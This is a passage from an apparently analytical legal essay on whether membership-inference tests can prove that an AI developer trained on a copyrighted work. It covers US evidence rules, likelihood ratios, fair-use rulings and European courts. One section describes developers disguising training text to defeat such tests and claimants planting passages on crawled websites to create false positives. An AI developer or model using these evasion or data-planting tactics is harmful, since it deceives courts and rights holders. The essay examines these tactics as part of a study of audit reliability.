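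The web addresses in a crawl can identify newspaper articles, but they may not show that a page contains several chapters of a novel under another title. To find those chapters, an examiner would have to search the crawled text, which is possible only if the developer kept it and the claimant knows it exists.

OpenAI says there is no evidence that it used the 4.5 million news articles in question. Detection would do little to settle this, because tests on single articles do little better than chance, and a positive result for a whole archive would not show which articles OpenAI had used.

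A company that builds on another developer's model, as Nvidia and Perplexity did with Llama 3, may have no records of the original training data. A claimant suing that company might have to seek those records from the original developer, because testing the later model may not show which company used the claimant's book.

People who have not yet sued have the least access to the records. A claimant normally needs a plausible complaint to get discovery, but may need discovery to learn what the developer used. The authors suing Databricks avoided this problem because the rest of their case was already under way when the court dismissed the DBRX claim. A novelist does not have that option if the book is in no known collection and the suspected developer discloses nothing.

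A positive test of her novel on a named model could supply the kind of specific allegation that was missing for Google's ten products. The test would only have to make it plausible that the model was trained on her novel, so the court might accept weaker evidence than it would require at trial. She would still need to rule out other obvious explanations for the result, such as quotation in reviews.

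## How a court could admit and weigh a membership test

An American court would consider a membership test in two stages. The judge first decides whether the test is admissible, meaning whether the jury may hear about it. If the test is admitted, the jury decides how much weight to give it alongside the other evidence. A test can be reliable enough to admit and still add very little to a claimant's case.

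### Rule 702

Jurors cannot interpret a loss score unaided, so a claimant would normally present a membership test through an expert witness. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs such testimony. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023), the party calling a qualified expert must show that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony meets four requirements:

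- The expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact.
- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- It comes from reliable principles and methods.
- The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

The phrase "more likely than not" entered the rule in December 2023. Many courts had let juries decide whether an expert had enough data or had applied a method properly. Carlton Fields' *Federal Rule Amendment Clarifies Requirements for Admitting Expert Testimony* quotes the drafting committee's note, which calls such rulings "an incorrect application" of the rule. If an expert compared a novel from 2019 only with novels from 2025, the judge would therefore have to decide whether that comparison could support the opinion. The jury could decide which of two experts to believe if they chose different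 but reasonable sets of comparison novels.

Under the requirement of sufficient data, a court could exclude some precise claims about error rates. Suppose an expert fixes a threshold, tests 100 comparable novels that the developer could not have used, and finds that one scores above it. The measured false-positive rate is 1 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 5.4 per cent. The expert could say that the rate is probably low, but would need to test many more novels to show that it is close to 1 per cent.

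The expert's conclusion must also match what the test measured. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that judges may exclude an opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. A high score on one passage would not by itself support an opinion that the developer trained on the whole novel.

Published research on other models and other works leaves a similar gap. Carlini quotes a ruling in a case about GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, in which the plaintiffs relied on one of his group's studies of memorisation. The court was unpersuaded, partly because the study did not focus exclusively on Copilot and "does not concern Plaintiffs' works". In a case about image generators, a defendant pointed to the small number of copies found in another of the group's studies, but the judge refused to let that defeat the artists' claims at the outset.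 Both rulings concerned whether the claims could proceed, so neither applied Rule 702. Even so, an expert who cites only published studies could expect the objection raised in the Copilot case.

### The *Daubert* factors

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested five factors for judges to consider when assessing a scientific method: whether anyone has tested it, whether it has been peer reviewed, its error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. A method can be admissible without satisfying all five.

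**Testing.** Researchers have repeatedly tried single-sequence tests on texts they knew were or were not in the training data. When members and non-members came from the same sources, most of the tests did little better than chance. Document-level tests have a shorter record. The OLMo 2 experiment is good evidence that training leaves a measurable trace, but an expert testifying against OpenAI would have to explain why its results should hold for a much larger model trained on undisclosed data.

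Peer-reviewed conferences have published both the leading single-sequence tests and the studies that exposed their weaknesses, so a judge cannot conclude much from the number of publications. The 2023 document-level test on Project Gutenberg books also passed peer review before its creators found that the two sets of books it compared differed in ways unrelated to the model. The newest document-level methods appeared in October and November 2026, so other researchers have had little time to look for similar faults.

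An expert's false-positive rate for a single passage is only as reliable as the comparison passages. A document-level test has the same problem and also needs more comparison material, because the expert must count errors by document rather than by passage. A random mark avoids both problems.

Lawyers can also calculate a rate from the wrong total. Carlini describes a legal filing that cited his group as having found 109 copied images among 175 million generated ones. The group had generated 500 images for each of 350,000 training images that the model might have memorised, so the relevant total was 350,000 and the rate was 500 times higher than the filing implied. An expert could make the same mistake with a language model by running 100 prompts on each of 200 books and reporting successes as a share of 20,000 prompts, when the dispute was about how many books the model had memorised.

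Examiners have no agreed protocol for membership tests. With a single-sequence test, they choose the score, the passage length and the threshold. With a document-level test, they also choose which passages to include and how to combine the scores. An examiner who tries many combinations will eventually find one that favours the client. Examiners could answer much of this objection by writing down their choices before scoring the disputed work and disclosing every test they run.

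The evidence rules are unlikely to supply such a protocol. According to Judicature's *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, Eric Lander, who co-chaired a project on forensic testimony for the president's science advisers, asked whether the rules committee could write a note setting reliability standards for that testimony. He learned that the committee's notes may only explain changes to the text of a rule.

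**General acceptance.** Researchers accept that membership scores can carry information about training data, but they disagree about whether a score can establish that a developer used a particular text. Some argue that no test on ordinary text can prove it. An expert who says that a result makes it somewhat more likely that the developer used the novel would therefore have more support than one who says that the result proves it.

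Together, the factors give a judge good reason to exclude testimony that a low loss on one passage proves the developer trained on a novel. A document-level test is more likely to be admitted if the expert has enough comparable documents and limits the opinion to what the error rates support. Even then, the judge could exclude it under Rule 403, which lets a court exclude relevant evidence when the risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its probative value. That risk is serious when a weak test has an impressive-sounding false-positive rate.

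### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to experts, including those who use AI. Law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that American evidence rules have a gap when other witnesses repeat an AI system's output, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). For example, an author might run her novel through a website that estimates whether a model was trained on it, then testify about the result without knowing how the website works.

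The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The original draft, quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, applied the requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, with an exception for basic scientific instruments. Judge Furman, who chairs the committee, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Others disagreed about whether the rule was needed yet and whether a party should always have to call an expert.

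The committee revised the draft in May 2026 but did not forward it. The new version covers only artificial intelligence and requires the party offering the evidence to give its opponent reasonable notice. That party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies.

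Rule 707 is not in force. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that it could not take effect for more than three years. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since reported that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

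The delay matters little for a claimant who calls a qualified expert, because Rule 702 already applies. Furman's report includes a draft committee note with questions a judge could usefully ask about any membership test, such as whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether someone else can reproduce its output, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to it. A test might not be reproducible if the model has been withdrawn.

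The draft note also says that a court should usually reject a system if nobody can explain how it reached its result, but that validation studies showing a low error rate may make up for the lack of an explanation. A membership test has a milder version of this problem. An expert can explain every step in calculating the score, but usually not why the model gave a particular word a particular probability.

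### The challenge to experts in the Mosaic case

The closest dispute now before an American court is in the authors' lawsuit against Databricks and MosaicML. PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026) reports that Judge Charles Breyer will hold a video hearing on 18 December 2026 on motions to exclude two experts, Shawn Shan and Mark Seeley, and on each side's request for summary judgment. He had not ruled on the motions by early December.

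One of the challenged opinions concerns whether a model memorised the authors' works. The expert used a language model as a judge, which generally means giving it text and instructions and asking for an assessment. A program that searches for matching words can find verbatim copying, but it cannot detect whether two passages are similar in plot or style. Researchers use language models for such judgments because people would take too long to read thousands of outputs.

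According to Mealey's *Mosaic Copyright Defendants* (2026), the defendants argue that the witness merely prompted ChatGPT and repeated its answers, and that the limitations of language models mean he does not qualify as an expert. The plaintiff authors reply, according to Mealey's *Authors* (2026), that he is an expert in how language models are trained and used and easily meets the low bar for admissibility. They say his use of a language model for testing is no reason to exclude his opinion that the disputed model memorises authors' styles and works.

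The defendants' objection is stronger if the expert accepted the language model's answers without checking them. The model's assessments can change with the wording of the prompt or the order of the passages. If the novel is famous, they may also partly reflect what the model learned about it elsewhere. But people make inconsistent judgments too, and an expert can measure a model's errors. The expert could mix in passages with a known relationship to the books, have readers assess a sample without seeing the model's answers, and report how often the readers and the model disagreed. Rule 702 gives Breyer good reason to look for such evidence.

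Databricks and MosaicML could also question whether a finding about style helps the jury. Copyright protects an author's expression but not a general style. A model might also have learned the style from other writers' imitations or from extracts on the web. Similar sentences and scenes would be better evidence of copying.

In *Khoury v. Intermountain Health Care*, a federal case about medical billing in Utah, an expert used ChatGPT to generate his report without telling the party that had hired him. According to Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025), the report contained false quotations and citations, and his use of ChatGPT came out when the other side questioned him under oath. In the Mosaic case, by contrast, the expert used a language model to carry out the analysis, and the authors openly defend that method. Breyer therefore has to consider whether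 the method works, and failures of honesty and proofreading like those in *Khoury* do not settle that question.

His ruling could influence how experts in later cases validate their tests, but it would not bind other judges or decide whether a loss-based membership test is admissible.

### From error rates to a likelihood ratio

If a judge admits a membership test, the weight of a positive result depends on its likelihood ratio:

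likelihood ratio = true-positive rate / false-positive rate

In the OLMo 2 experiment, the basic document-level score detected 3.8 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. A positive result was therefore 3.8 times as likely for a document in the training data as for one outside it.

To find the probability that the developer used the work, the jury also needs a starting point, called the prior probability. Bayes' rule combines the two using odds, where a probability of 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9:

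posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

With a prior of 10 per cent and a likelihood ratio of 3.8, the posterior odds are (1/9) × 3.8, or about 0.42. That is a probability of 0.42/1.42, or 30 per cent. If the prior is 50 per cent, the odds are 1 × 3.8 and the probability is 79 per cent.

The table shows the probability after a positive result for four detection rates, all at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The 31.4 per cent rate is an invented example of a stronger test, and the others come from the OLMo 2 experiment. The 1.3 per cent rate was obtained with an earlier version of the model for comparison, which is about the best most claimants could hope for. The 79 per cent rate is a rough figure for papers that the researchers inserted eight times.

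| Members detected | Likelihood ratio | Prior of 1% | Prior of 10% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 1.3 | 1.3% | 13% | 57% |
| 3.8% | 3.8 | 4% | 30% | 79% |
| 31.4% | 31.4 | 24% | 78% | 97% |
| 79% | 79 | 44% | 90% | 99% |

A negative result from a test with a low detection rate is very weak evidence that a developer left a book out of its training data. At a detection rate of 3.8 per cent, the test returns a negative result for 96.2 per cent of members and 99 per cent of non-members. The likelihood ratio for a negative result is therefore 96.2/99, or 0.97, which lowers a prior probability of membership of 50 per cent to 49.3 per cent. Even at a detection rate of 31.4 per cent, a negative result would lower the same prior only to 41 per cent.

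### The civil standard of proof

In an American civil case, the claimant generally has to persuade the jury that each necessary fact is more likely true than not. If a jury expressed its view as a probability, it would have to be above 50 per cent. To reach that level, the prior probability would have to exceed about 21 per cent with a likelihood ratio of 3.8, but only about 3 per cent with a ratio of 31.4.

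Under Rule 702, the judge must find it more likely than not that the expert's testimony meets the rule's requirements. The claimant must prove to the same standard that the developer used the book, but does not have to do so for the testimony to be admitted. A test that raises the probability of use from 10 to 30 per cent could therefore be admissible, though the claimant would lose without other evidence.

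The prior has to come from that other evidence. If the developer downloaded a pirate archive containing the novel and trained on most of its contents, the prior may be well above 50 per cent. If the only link to the novel is that the developer trains on large amounts of text, people could reasonably choose very different priors. An expert can avoid choosing one by reporting the likelihood ratio and leaving the jury to combine it with the other evidence. The expert could also show the results for several priors, as the table does, so that jurors can see how much the result depends on the prior.

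### Reading 1 per cent as 99 per cent certainty

A lawyer might tell a jury that a positive result from a test with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent makes it 99 per cent certain that the developer used the novel. This confuses the probability of a positive result if the developer did not use the novel with the probability that the developer did not use the novel if the result is positive. The mistake is often called the prosecutor's fallacy.

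Suppose a developer has an archive of 10,000 books. Its records show that it trained on 1,000 of them but not which ones, so the prior probability that it used any given book is 10 per cent. A test with a detection rate of 3.8 per cent will flag about 38 of the 1,000 used books. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, it will also flag about 90 of the 9,000 unused ones. Only about 30 per cent of the 128 flagged books were used in training, so most of the positive results are wrong even though the false-positive rate is only 1 per cent.

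In its note to the 2023 amendment, quoted in JD Supra's *Rule 702 Has Been Amended*, the rules committee advises forensic experts to avoid claims of absolute certainty if their method is subjective and could be wrong. Much of a membership test is arithmetic, but choosing the comparison texts requires judgment. An expert should therefore report the error rate and the assumptions behind it, without claiming certainty.

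A p-value can mislead in the same way. Suppose a novel scores so highly that only one in 1,000 unused novels would match it. If 20 per cent of used novels score that highly, the likelihood ratio for reaching that score is 200. If only 0.5 per cent do, the ratio is 5. An expert who knows only the p-value cannot tell the jury which ratio applies.

A small error in the false-positive rate can also greatly change the weight of a positive result, and nobody can measure that rate directly for a disputed text. If the true rate for books like the claimant's is 2 per cent instead of 1 and the detection rate stays at 3.8 per cent, the likelihood ratio falls from 3.8 to 1.9. If the true rate is 3.8 per cent, the ratio is 1 and the result has no value as evidence. The data in the earlier example, with one false positive among 100 comparison novels, could not rule out a rate that high.

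Multiplying the likelihood ratios for several passages from the same book can exaggerate the evidence, because the passages' scores are correlated. Three positive passages with ratios of 3.8 each would give a combined ratio of about 55 if they were independent, but the real figure could be much lower. An expert should instead calculate one ratio for the whole document, using the error rates of a document-level test.

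### Whether a test must survive evasion

A developer that expects to be sued might alter its training text to make detection harder. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, considered what this would mean for membership tests in court. In their scenario, a prosecutor presents a text and claims that a model was trained on it. The accused developer controls the training data and may have changed the text while keeping its meaning. A judge has to decide without seeing the training data.

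Ertan and colleagues argue that a membership test is reliable for copyright auditing only if disguising the training text does not change the test's decision. In their experiments, disguising the text made existing tests much less accurate. They conclude that membership tests alone are not enough for such audits. They also say their model describes a technical threat and does not propose a legal standard.

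Their conclusion is right for a court that would have to rely on the test alone, especially after a negative result, because a developer should not be able to escape liability by disguising a book and then citing that result. But evidence can be useful without withstanding every possible evasion. It is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Under a proposed amendment described by Furman, the judge would ask whether a jury could reasonably find that the evidence meets this standard.

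The possibility of evasion reduces the weight of a positive result without removing it. Suppose there is an even chance that a developer that used the book disguised it so well that the test would flag it only 1 per cent of the time, the same rate as for a book the developer never used. The average detection rate would fall from 3.8 to 2.4 per cent, and the likelihood ratio from 3.8 to 2.4. With a prior of 50 per cent, a positive result would then give a 71 per cent probability that the developer used the book, instead of 79. For the stronger test, the ratio would fall from 31.4 to 16.2 and the probability from 97 to 94 per cent.

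A claimant could make the test more likely to falsely indicate that a developer used the book, for example by planting copies of a passage on websites the developer was likely to crawl. Disguising the training text does not in itself increase this risk. A judge would therefore want to know who could have influenced the result and in which direction.

A test that depended only on meaning could also produce false positives. If two reporters independently described the same event and the developer used only one of their articles, the test could be positive for both. Some sensitivity to wording is useful because an author's choice of words is part of what copyright protects.

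Real judges also have more information than the judge in this model, because they can order a developer to produce its files and its employees to testify. Ertan and colleagues note that the *Bartz* ruling on fair use relied entirely on documents and admissions, and they expect technical evidence to matter more when a developer admits nothing. Even then, a developer must copy a book before disguising it, and both steps may leave records. A positive test could strengthen the case for examining those records, but it would add little once the claimant had found the book there.

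### Courts in continental Europe

In continental Europe, professional judges decide most civil cases and evaluate the evidence freely, giving it the weight they think it deserves and explaining their reasons. Courts there generally have no separate hearing to protect a jury from unreliable experts. A German judge could therefore consider a weak membership test but give it almost no weight. The Munich judges evaluated the evidence freely when they ruled out coincidence in the song lyrics case, without a statistical test.

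German courts usually choose their own expert when they need technical advice. They treat a report commissioned by the claimant mainly as part of the claimant's argument, although they must still consider it. A court-appointed expert has less reason to select favourable comparison texts, but could still choose poor ones. The parties would need access to the code, the scores and the comparison texts to find such a mistake.

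The German standard of proof is also higher. The judge must normally be convinced of a fact to a degree that leaves no reasonable doubt in practical terms. A probability of 79 per cent would be enough for an American jury that accepted the calculation, but a German judge could still find that the claimant had not proved use.

English civil courts decide whether a disputed fact is more likely than not to be true, and each side often calls its own expert, who owes a duty to the court. In *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*, So (2026) reported in November that a judge had instructed experts to be open about their use of AI, in line with a Civil Justice Council recommendation. An expert who used a language model to judge memorisation would then have to disclose it, and the other side could ask how often the model's judgments were wrong.

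## What a finding settles in law and what it leaves open

If a court accepts that a document containing the claimant's novel was in the training data, the finding shows that someone copied the novel, because training a model on a text requires copying it. The developer may still win. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Meta downloaded every book whose copyright the plaintiffs held, at least 666 copies in all. Meta did not dispute that the plaintiffs had a basic case of infringement of their reproduction right, but it defeated the training claim by relying on fair use.

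### Ownership and permission

The claimant still has to prove that she owns the copyright, and the developer may argue that it had a licence. Neither ownership nor a licence affects how a model scores the text.

A licence may also come from someone who had no right to grant it. When Meta tried to license books for training, it found that publishers generally did not hold the right to license them for that purpose, and those that did held it only for certain regions. Individual authors held the right, and no organisation licensed it on their behalf. A developer that paid a publisher might therefore still lack the rights holder's permission.

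The terms of a licence matter too. The parties could agree that OpenAI trained on the New York Times Annotated Corpus and still disagree about whether the corpus's non-commercial licence allowed the training.

Lack of permission is sometimes easier to prove than copying. Ross asked to license Westlaw's content and turned to LegalEase after Thomson Reuters refused, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). Thomson Reuters still had to prove which headnotes LegalEase's memos had copied.

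### Source, date and place of the copying

Suppose two developers train identical models on identical files of a novel, but one bought its file and the other downloaded it from a pirate library. The resulting models will be the same, so testing them could not show which developer paid. A test can help only if the pirated text differs from the published one, for example because it contains scanning errors.

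The date of copying matters because American law gives a copyright owner three years to sue. Each act of copying has its own three-year period, which many courts begin only when the owner discovered the copying or should have discovered it. Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat* reports that Anthropic has invoked the limit against authors who opted out of the *Bartz* settlement. A positive test shows only that the copying happened before training ended. If a developer downloaded a novel in 2021 and copied it again for training in 2025, a lawsuit filed in 2026 might be too late for the download but in time for the training copy. The owner would need records of both dates.

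Dates also matter in the European Union, where a valid opt-out takes commercial copying outside the text-and-data-mining exception. Suppose a newspaper adds an opt-out to its website in January 2024, and a model released in 2025 tests positive for one of the newspaper's 2022 articles. The developer may have copied the article before the opt-out, which would probably remain lawful. It may instead have copied the article afterwards, or from another website that had no opt-out.

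An owner can sometimes narrow down when a developer collected a text by testing wording that changed. If a newspaper corrected an article in March 2024 and the model reproduces the corrected paragraph, the developer probably collected a copy after that date. Random marks in the text could date the collection more reliably if the owner replaced them every month and recorded each change.

Copyright law is also territorial. Getty dropped its training claim against Stability AI in London, and proof that the company had used every one of Getty's photographs would not have been enough to save it, because a model's behaviour does not show whether it was trained in the United Kingdom. But training outside Europe does not block every European claim. In *Suno*, the Munich court ruled on copying that took place in the United States.

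### Who made the copy

A developer may obtain training data from a supplier that did the copying. In *Ross*, LegalEase and its subcontractor drafted the memos, but Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross did not contest on appeal that their actions were attributable to it. A developer that bought a general dataset it had not commissioned might have a better argument that the supplier alone was responsible for the original copying. The developer would still be responsible for the copies it made when it stored the dataset and trained on it.

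The supplier may also have a defence that the developer lacks. In *Kneschke v. LAION* (2024), the Hamburg Regional Court held that a non-profit could rely on the German exception for scientific research when it downloaded a photograph to compile an image dataset. A higher court upheld the result in 2025. A company that trained a commercial model on the same photograph would need its own defence.

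### Fair use in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*

Fair use can make a finding of membership irrelevant, because a court can assume that the developer copied the work and decide only whether the copying was lawful. The developer must prove the defence. In June 2025, two judges in the same California district ruled on fair use within days of each other. Wakefield, Hayes and colleagues compare the decisions in *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs Is*.

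In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup considered Anthropic's training on books separately from how it acquired them. He held that training Claude was fair use because its purpose was so different from that of the books. He also held that Anthropic's buying printed books, scanning them and destroying the paper copies was fair use. But downloading pirated books to build a permanent central library was not, he held, and he sent the claims over that library to trial. The parties settled before trial.

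Proof that Anthropic had trained on a particular book would have supported the authors' claim over training, which they lost, but not their claims over downloads, which Anthropic paid to settle.

In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria also found the training highly transformative, but he thought the effect on the market for the books mattered more. He considered three kinds of harm:

- **Reproduction.** Readers might get the books from Llama instead of buying them. The authors could not show this, because Llama reproduced so little of their books.
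- **Lost licence fees.** The authors said that Meta had deprived them of payment for training. Chhabria rejected this as circular, because an owner could make the same complaint in every fair use case. Alsup also rejected it.
- **Market dilution.** People might use Llama to produce large numbers of competing books that did not copy the authors' text. Chhabria expected this argument to defeat fair use in many cases, but the authors barely raised it and offered no evidence that it had affected their own books.

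Alsup had dismissed the dilution argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing books. Chhabria replied that one person with a language model can generate far more books with far less effort than a schoolchild. He stressed that his ruling covered only the 13 plaintiffs and did not establish that Meta's training was lawful.

To prove dilution, the authors would have had to show that Llama could write books that competed with theirs and that the competition reduced their sales. They would also have had to compare the result with a world in which developers could not train on copyrighted books. A membership test provides none of this evidence. The comparison concerns copyrighted books in general, so even certain proof that Meta used one memoir would be almost no evidence of harm to that memoir's market.

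The judges also disagreed about pirated downloads. Chhabria considered them in light of their eventual purpose and found Meta's downloads transformative because Meta used them for training, so evidence of training can help the developer under his approach. The authors argued that Meta had downloaded some copies it never trained on, and that those could not be fair use. Chhabria found no evidence that such copies existed, and added that fair use does not require a developer to make as few copies as possible. Under Alsup's approach, Anthropic had to justify its pirated library separately from the training, even if it had trained on every book in the library.

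The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* alleged that Meta had distributed their books by using file-sharing software that can upload parts of a file to other users while it downloads the rest. This claim did not concern training, and the fair use ruling left it open. No test on Llama could prove it, because the uploading would have left no trace in the model.

### The Third Circuit's ruling in *Ross*

The Third Circuit reached the opposite result in September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the decision the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Ross had argued that it used the headnotes only for training and never displayed them to users. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), the court accepted that this "intermediate step" was arguably a slight difference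 in use. But Westlaw and Ross both used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, so the use was "minimally transformative at best".

*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the court dealt with the other factors. The headnotes were published and largely factual, which slightly favoured Ross. On the amount taken, Ross pointed out that it had used only 0.08 per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The court answered that Ross had taken more than it needed, since it could have written its questions from about ten million freely available opinions. It also noted that each headnote was a complete work, and Ross had taken all of each one it copied. The effect on the market favoured Thomson Reuters because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw.

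The court limited the reach of its decision, calling the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noting that Ross's system was not generative. It also left open whether a headnote that repeats an opinion word for word is original enough for copyright. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect other AI cases to test the reasoning almost immediately.

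The Ross ruling does not bind the courts in California or New York, but the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, has cited it in the OpenAI litigation to argue that AI training is not transformative. OpenAI can answer that ChatGPT has many uses that its training texts do not. A company that trained a news chatbot on newspaper articles and sold it to newspaper readers would be more like Ross. Chhabria made a similar point in *Kadrey*, saying that training a model specifically to produce competing works could be less transformative than training a general-purpose one.

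### Membership as "access"

When American claimants cannot prove copying directly, they can prove it indirectly by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are similar in ways that suggest copying. Access means a reasonable opportunity to see or copy the work. *GenAI Copyright Evidence with Operational Meaning*, by Chien, Saha and colleagues, proposed measurable tests for both elements, using membership inference for access and reconstruction of the work for similarity. *The Access–Similarity Lens*, by Saha, Huang and colleagues, developed the idea further and applied it to the claim that a model is itself a copy of a work.

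Their test for access is a game between a developer and a copyright owner. The developer flips a coin to decide whether to train a model with or without the texts that share the work's protected expression. The owner receives the model, the work and the rest of the training data, then has to say which way the coin fell. An accusation meets the standard (α, β) if:

P(positive result | trained with those texts) ≥ α

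P(positive result | trained without them) ≤ β

If α is 0.9 and β is 0.01, for example, the owner's method must detect at least 90 per cent of real uses and produce false accusations at most 1 per cent of the time.

To show similarity, the owner tries to reconstruct the work from the model using only partial information about the work, such as a description. The attempt succeeds if the result is close enough to the original on a chosen distance measure, and the standard sets how often the owner must succeed.

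The framework improves on tests for one exact text because it counts any training text that shares the work's protected expression, so a syndicated copy of an article counts as use of the article. It also makes the error rates explicit. But as Zhang and colleagues pointed out, an outsider can rarely measure the false-positive rate for a commercial model.

Proof of training would also establish more than access, because a developer that trained on a novel has copied it. If the training files contain the novel, the copyright owner has direct proof of copying and does not need to infer it from access and similarity. She can compare the file with her book to confirm that it contains her protected expression. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* established a basic case of infringement this way, although Llama could reproduce very little of their work.

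Indirect proof remains useful when the records are incomplete or when the claim concerns output. In *Ross*, Judge Bibas compared the memo questions with the headnotes and did not need a numerical measure of distance or an expert to find substantial similarity. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit quotes his explanation that he was "an ordinary user of Westlaw headnotes".

The framework also has a standard that developers can use to defend themselves. A model meets it if no method with a false-positive rate of at most β can detect use of the work more than α of the time. Saha and colleagues show that a developer can achieve this through differential privacy, a way of training that mathematically limits how much any small group of texts can affect the model. The limit is:

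α = e^ε × β + δ

A smaller ε or δ means stronger privacy. With ε = 1, δ close to zero and β = 1 per cent, α is about 2.7 per cent. A developer could meet this standard even after training on the novel, because the standard limits only how often anyone could detect the use. A court should therefore not treat meeting it as evidence that the developer left the novel out.

### Which evidence supports which claim

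One novel can give rise to several claims, each requiring different evidence. The table shows what each kind of evidence can contribute.

| Claim | Sequence-level evidence | Document-level evidence | Documentary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training copy | Suggests use of a passage, but the source may be a quotation | Supports an inference that the developer trained on much or all of the work | Training files and logs can prove use directly |
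| Acquisition copy | Suggests that the developer had the text; an unusual misprint may point to the source | Suggests that the developer had most of the text, but not how it got it | Download logs, receipts and file hashes can identify the source and date |
| Copy in the model | Extraction shows that the model retained a passage | Combined extractions show how much of the work the model retained; a membership score does not | Dataset records show how often the work appeared, but not what the model retained |
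| Infringing output | Comparison shows what an answer took from the work | Makes independent creation less likely | Chat logs show what users received and whether the chatbot searched the web |
| Removed copyright notices | A model that predicts an article but not its byline offers a weak hint | Adds little | Cleaning code, files from before and after cleaning, and messages about the purpose |
| Breach of an opt-out | Can help to date the copying if the wording or a random mark changed | Suggests use, but usually not its date or source | Crawl logs and saved copies of the website's opt-out |

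The claim about copyright notices comes from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American statute that restricts the removal of information such as the author's name. The owner must show that the defendant removed it intentionally and had reason to know that this would enable or conceal infringement. A model's failure to predict a byline is weak evidence of removal because the developer may have collected a copy that never had one. Fair use can defeat this claim too, because a lawful training copy leaves no infringement to conceal. In his fair use ruling, Chhabria said he would also grant Meta judgment on the authors' notice claim.

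### What a negative finding means

A model may retain too little of a work for any test to detect, and *Kadrey* shows how easily a court could mistake a lack of substantial output for a lack of use. The books were in Llama's training data, but Meta had trained the model further to stop it from reproducing copyrighted text, and Judge Chhabria thought this had apparently worked.

A finding that a model does not reproduce enough text to harm the market does not mean that the examiner found no trace of the work. In *Kadrey*, the plaintiffs' expert tested the Llama model most prone to repetition, and it produced 50 words and punctuation marks from their books in 60 per cent of her tests. That was too little to replace a book, but if the prose was distinctive, a match of 50 consecutive tokens could still be strong evidence that the passage was in the training data.

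A negative result may not clear a developer, even when the test is fairly sensitive. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the test missed about 21 per cent of papers that appeared eight times, so the likelihood ratio of a negative result for such a paper would be 21/99, or 0.21. If other evidence, such as the download of a pirate archive, had already put the probability of use at 90 per cent, the negative result would lower it only to about 66 per cent, and the developer would still be more likely than not to have used the work.

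A negative result for a whole catalogue can be stronger evidence, but mainly against the claim that the developer used all of it. The OLMo 2 researchers' figure of 87 pairs, for the kind of reference model a claimant might obtain, applies only if one document in every pair was in the training data. If the developer had used only one in ten of the suspected documents, the average signal would be a tenth as large and the test would need about 100 times as many pairs, or 8,700. A publisher with 87 novels could therefore get a negative result even if the developer had trained on eight or nine of them.

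A negative result also applies only to the model that the examiner tested. The developer may have used the novel in another model or in an early experiment. Meta first downloaded LibGen in October 2022 to find out whether its books would be useful for training, and decided to train on them the following spring. Meta would have made these copies even if it had decided not to train on them.

### What a developer would need to prove non-use

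The claimant must prove copying, so a developer does not normally have to prove that it left a work out of its training data. It can win by showing that the claimant lacks adequate evidence. Proof that the developer did not use the work becomes important when the claimant has a strong circumstantial case, or if the law shifts the burden of proof to the developer.

A test on the model is unlikely to be enough to show that the developer did not use a work. For a negative result to lower the probability of use from 50 per cent to below 5 per cent, a test with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would have to detect about 95 per cent of comparable works that the developer had used. The document-level scores in the OLMo 2 experiment detected less than 10 per cent of documents that appeared once. A developer knows which other novels it trained on, so it could measure its test's detection rate properly,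 but it would probably find the rate far too low.

The developer would need to rely mainly on its records:

1. **A complete inventory.** It would have to cover every stage of training, including data from suppliers. If the developer started from another company's model, it would need that company's records as well.
2. **Proof that the inventory is accurate.** Hashes recorded when training took place could show that nobody had altered the files since. Training logs would have to show that the developer used those files and no others.
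3. **A search for the work in all its forms.** The search would have to find partial copies, other editions and files with the wrong title, as well as exact matches.
4. **A measured error rate for the search.** The developer could add altered copies of known books to the files and count how many the search missed. If it found all 300 of them, the developer could say with 95 per cent confidence that the search missed no more than about 1 per cent of copies like these.

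A developer that has deleted a dataset can no longer search it, although a reliable list of its contents might be an adequate substitute. Without such a list, the developer could honestly say only that it found no copy in the data it still had.

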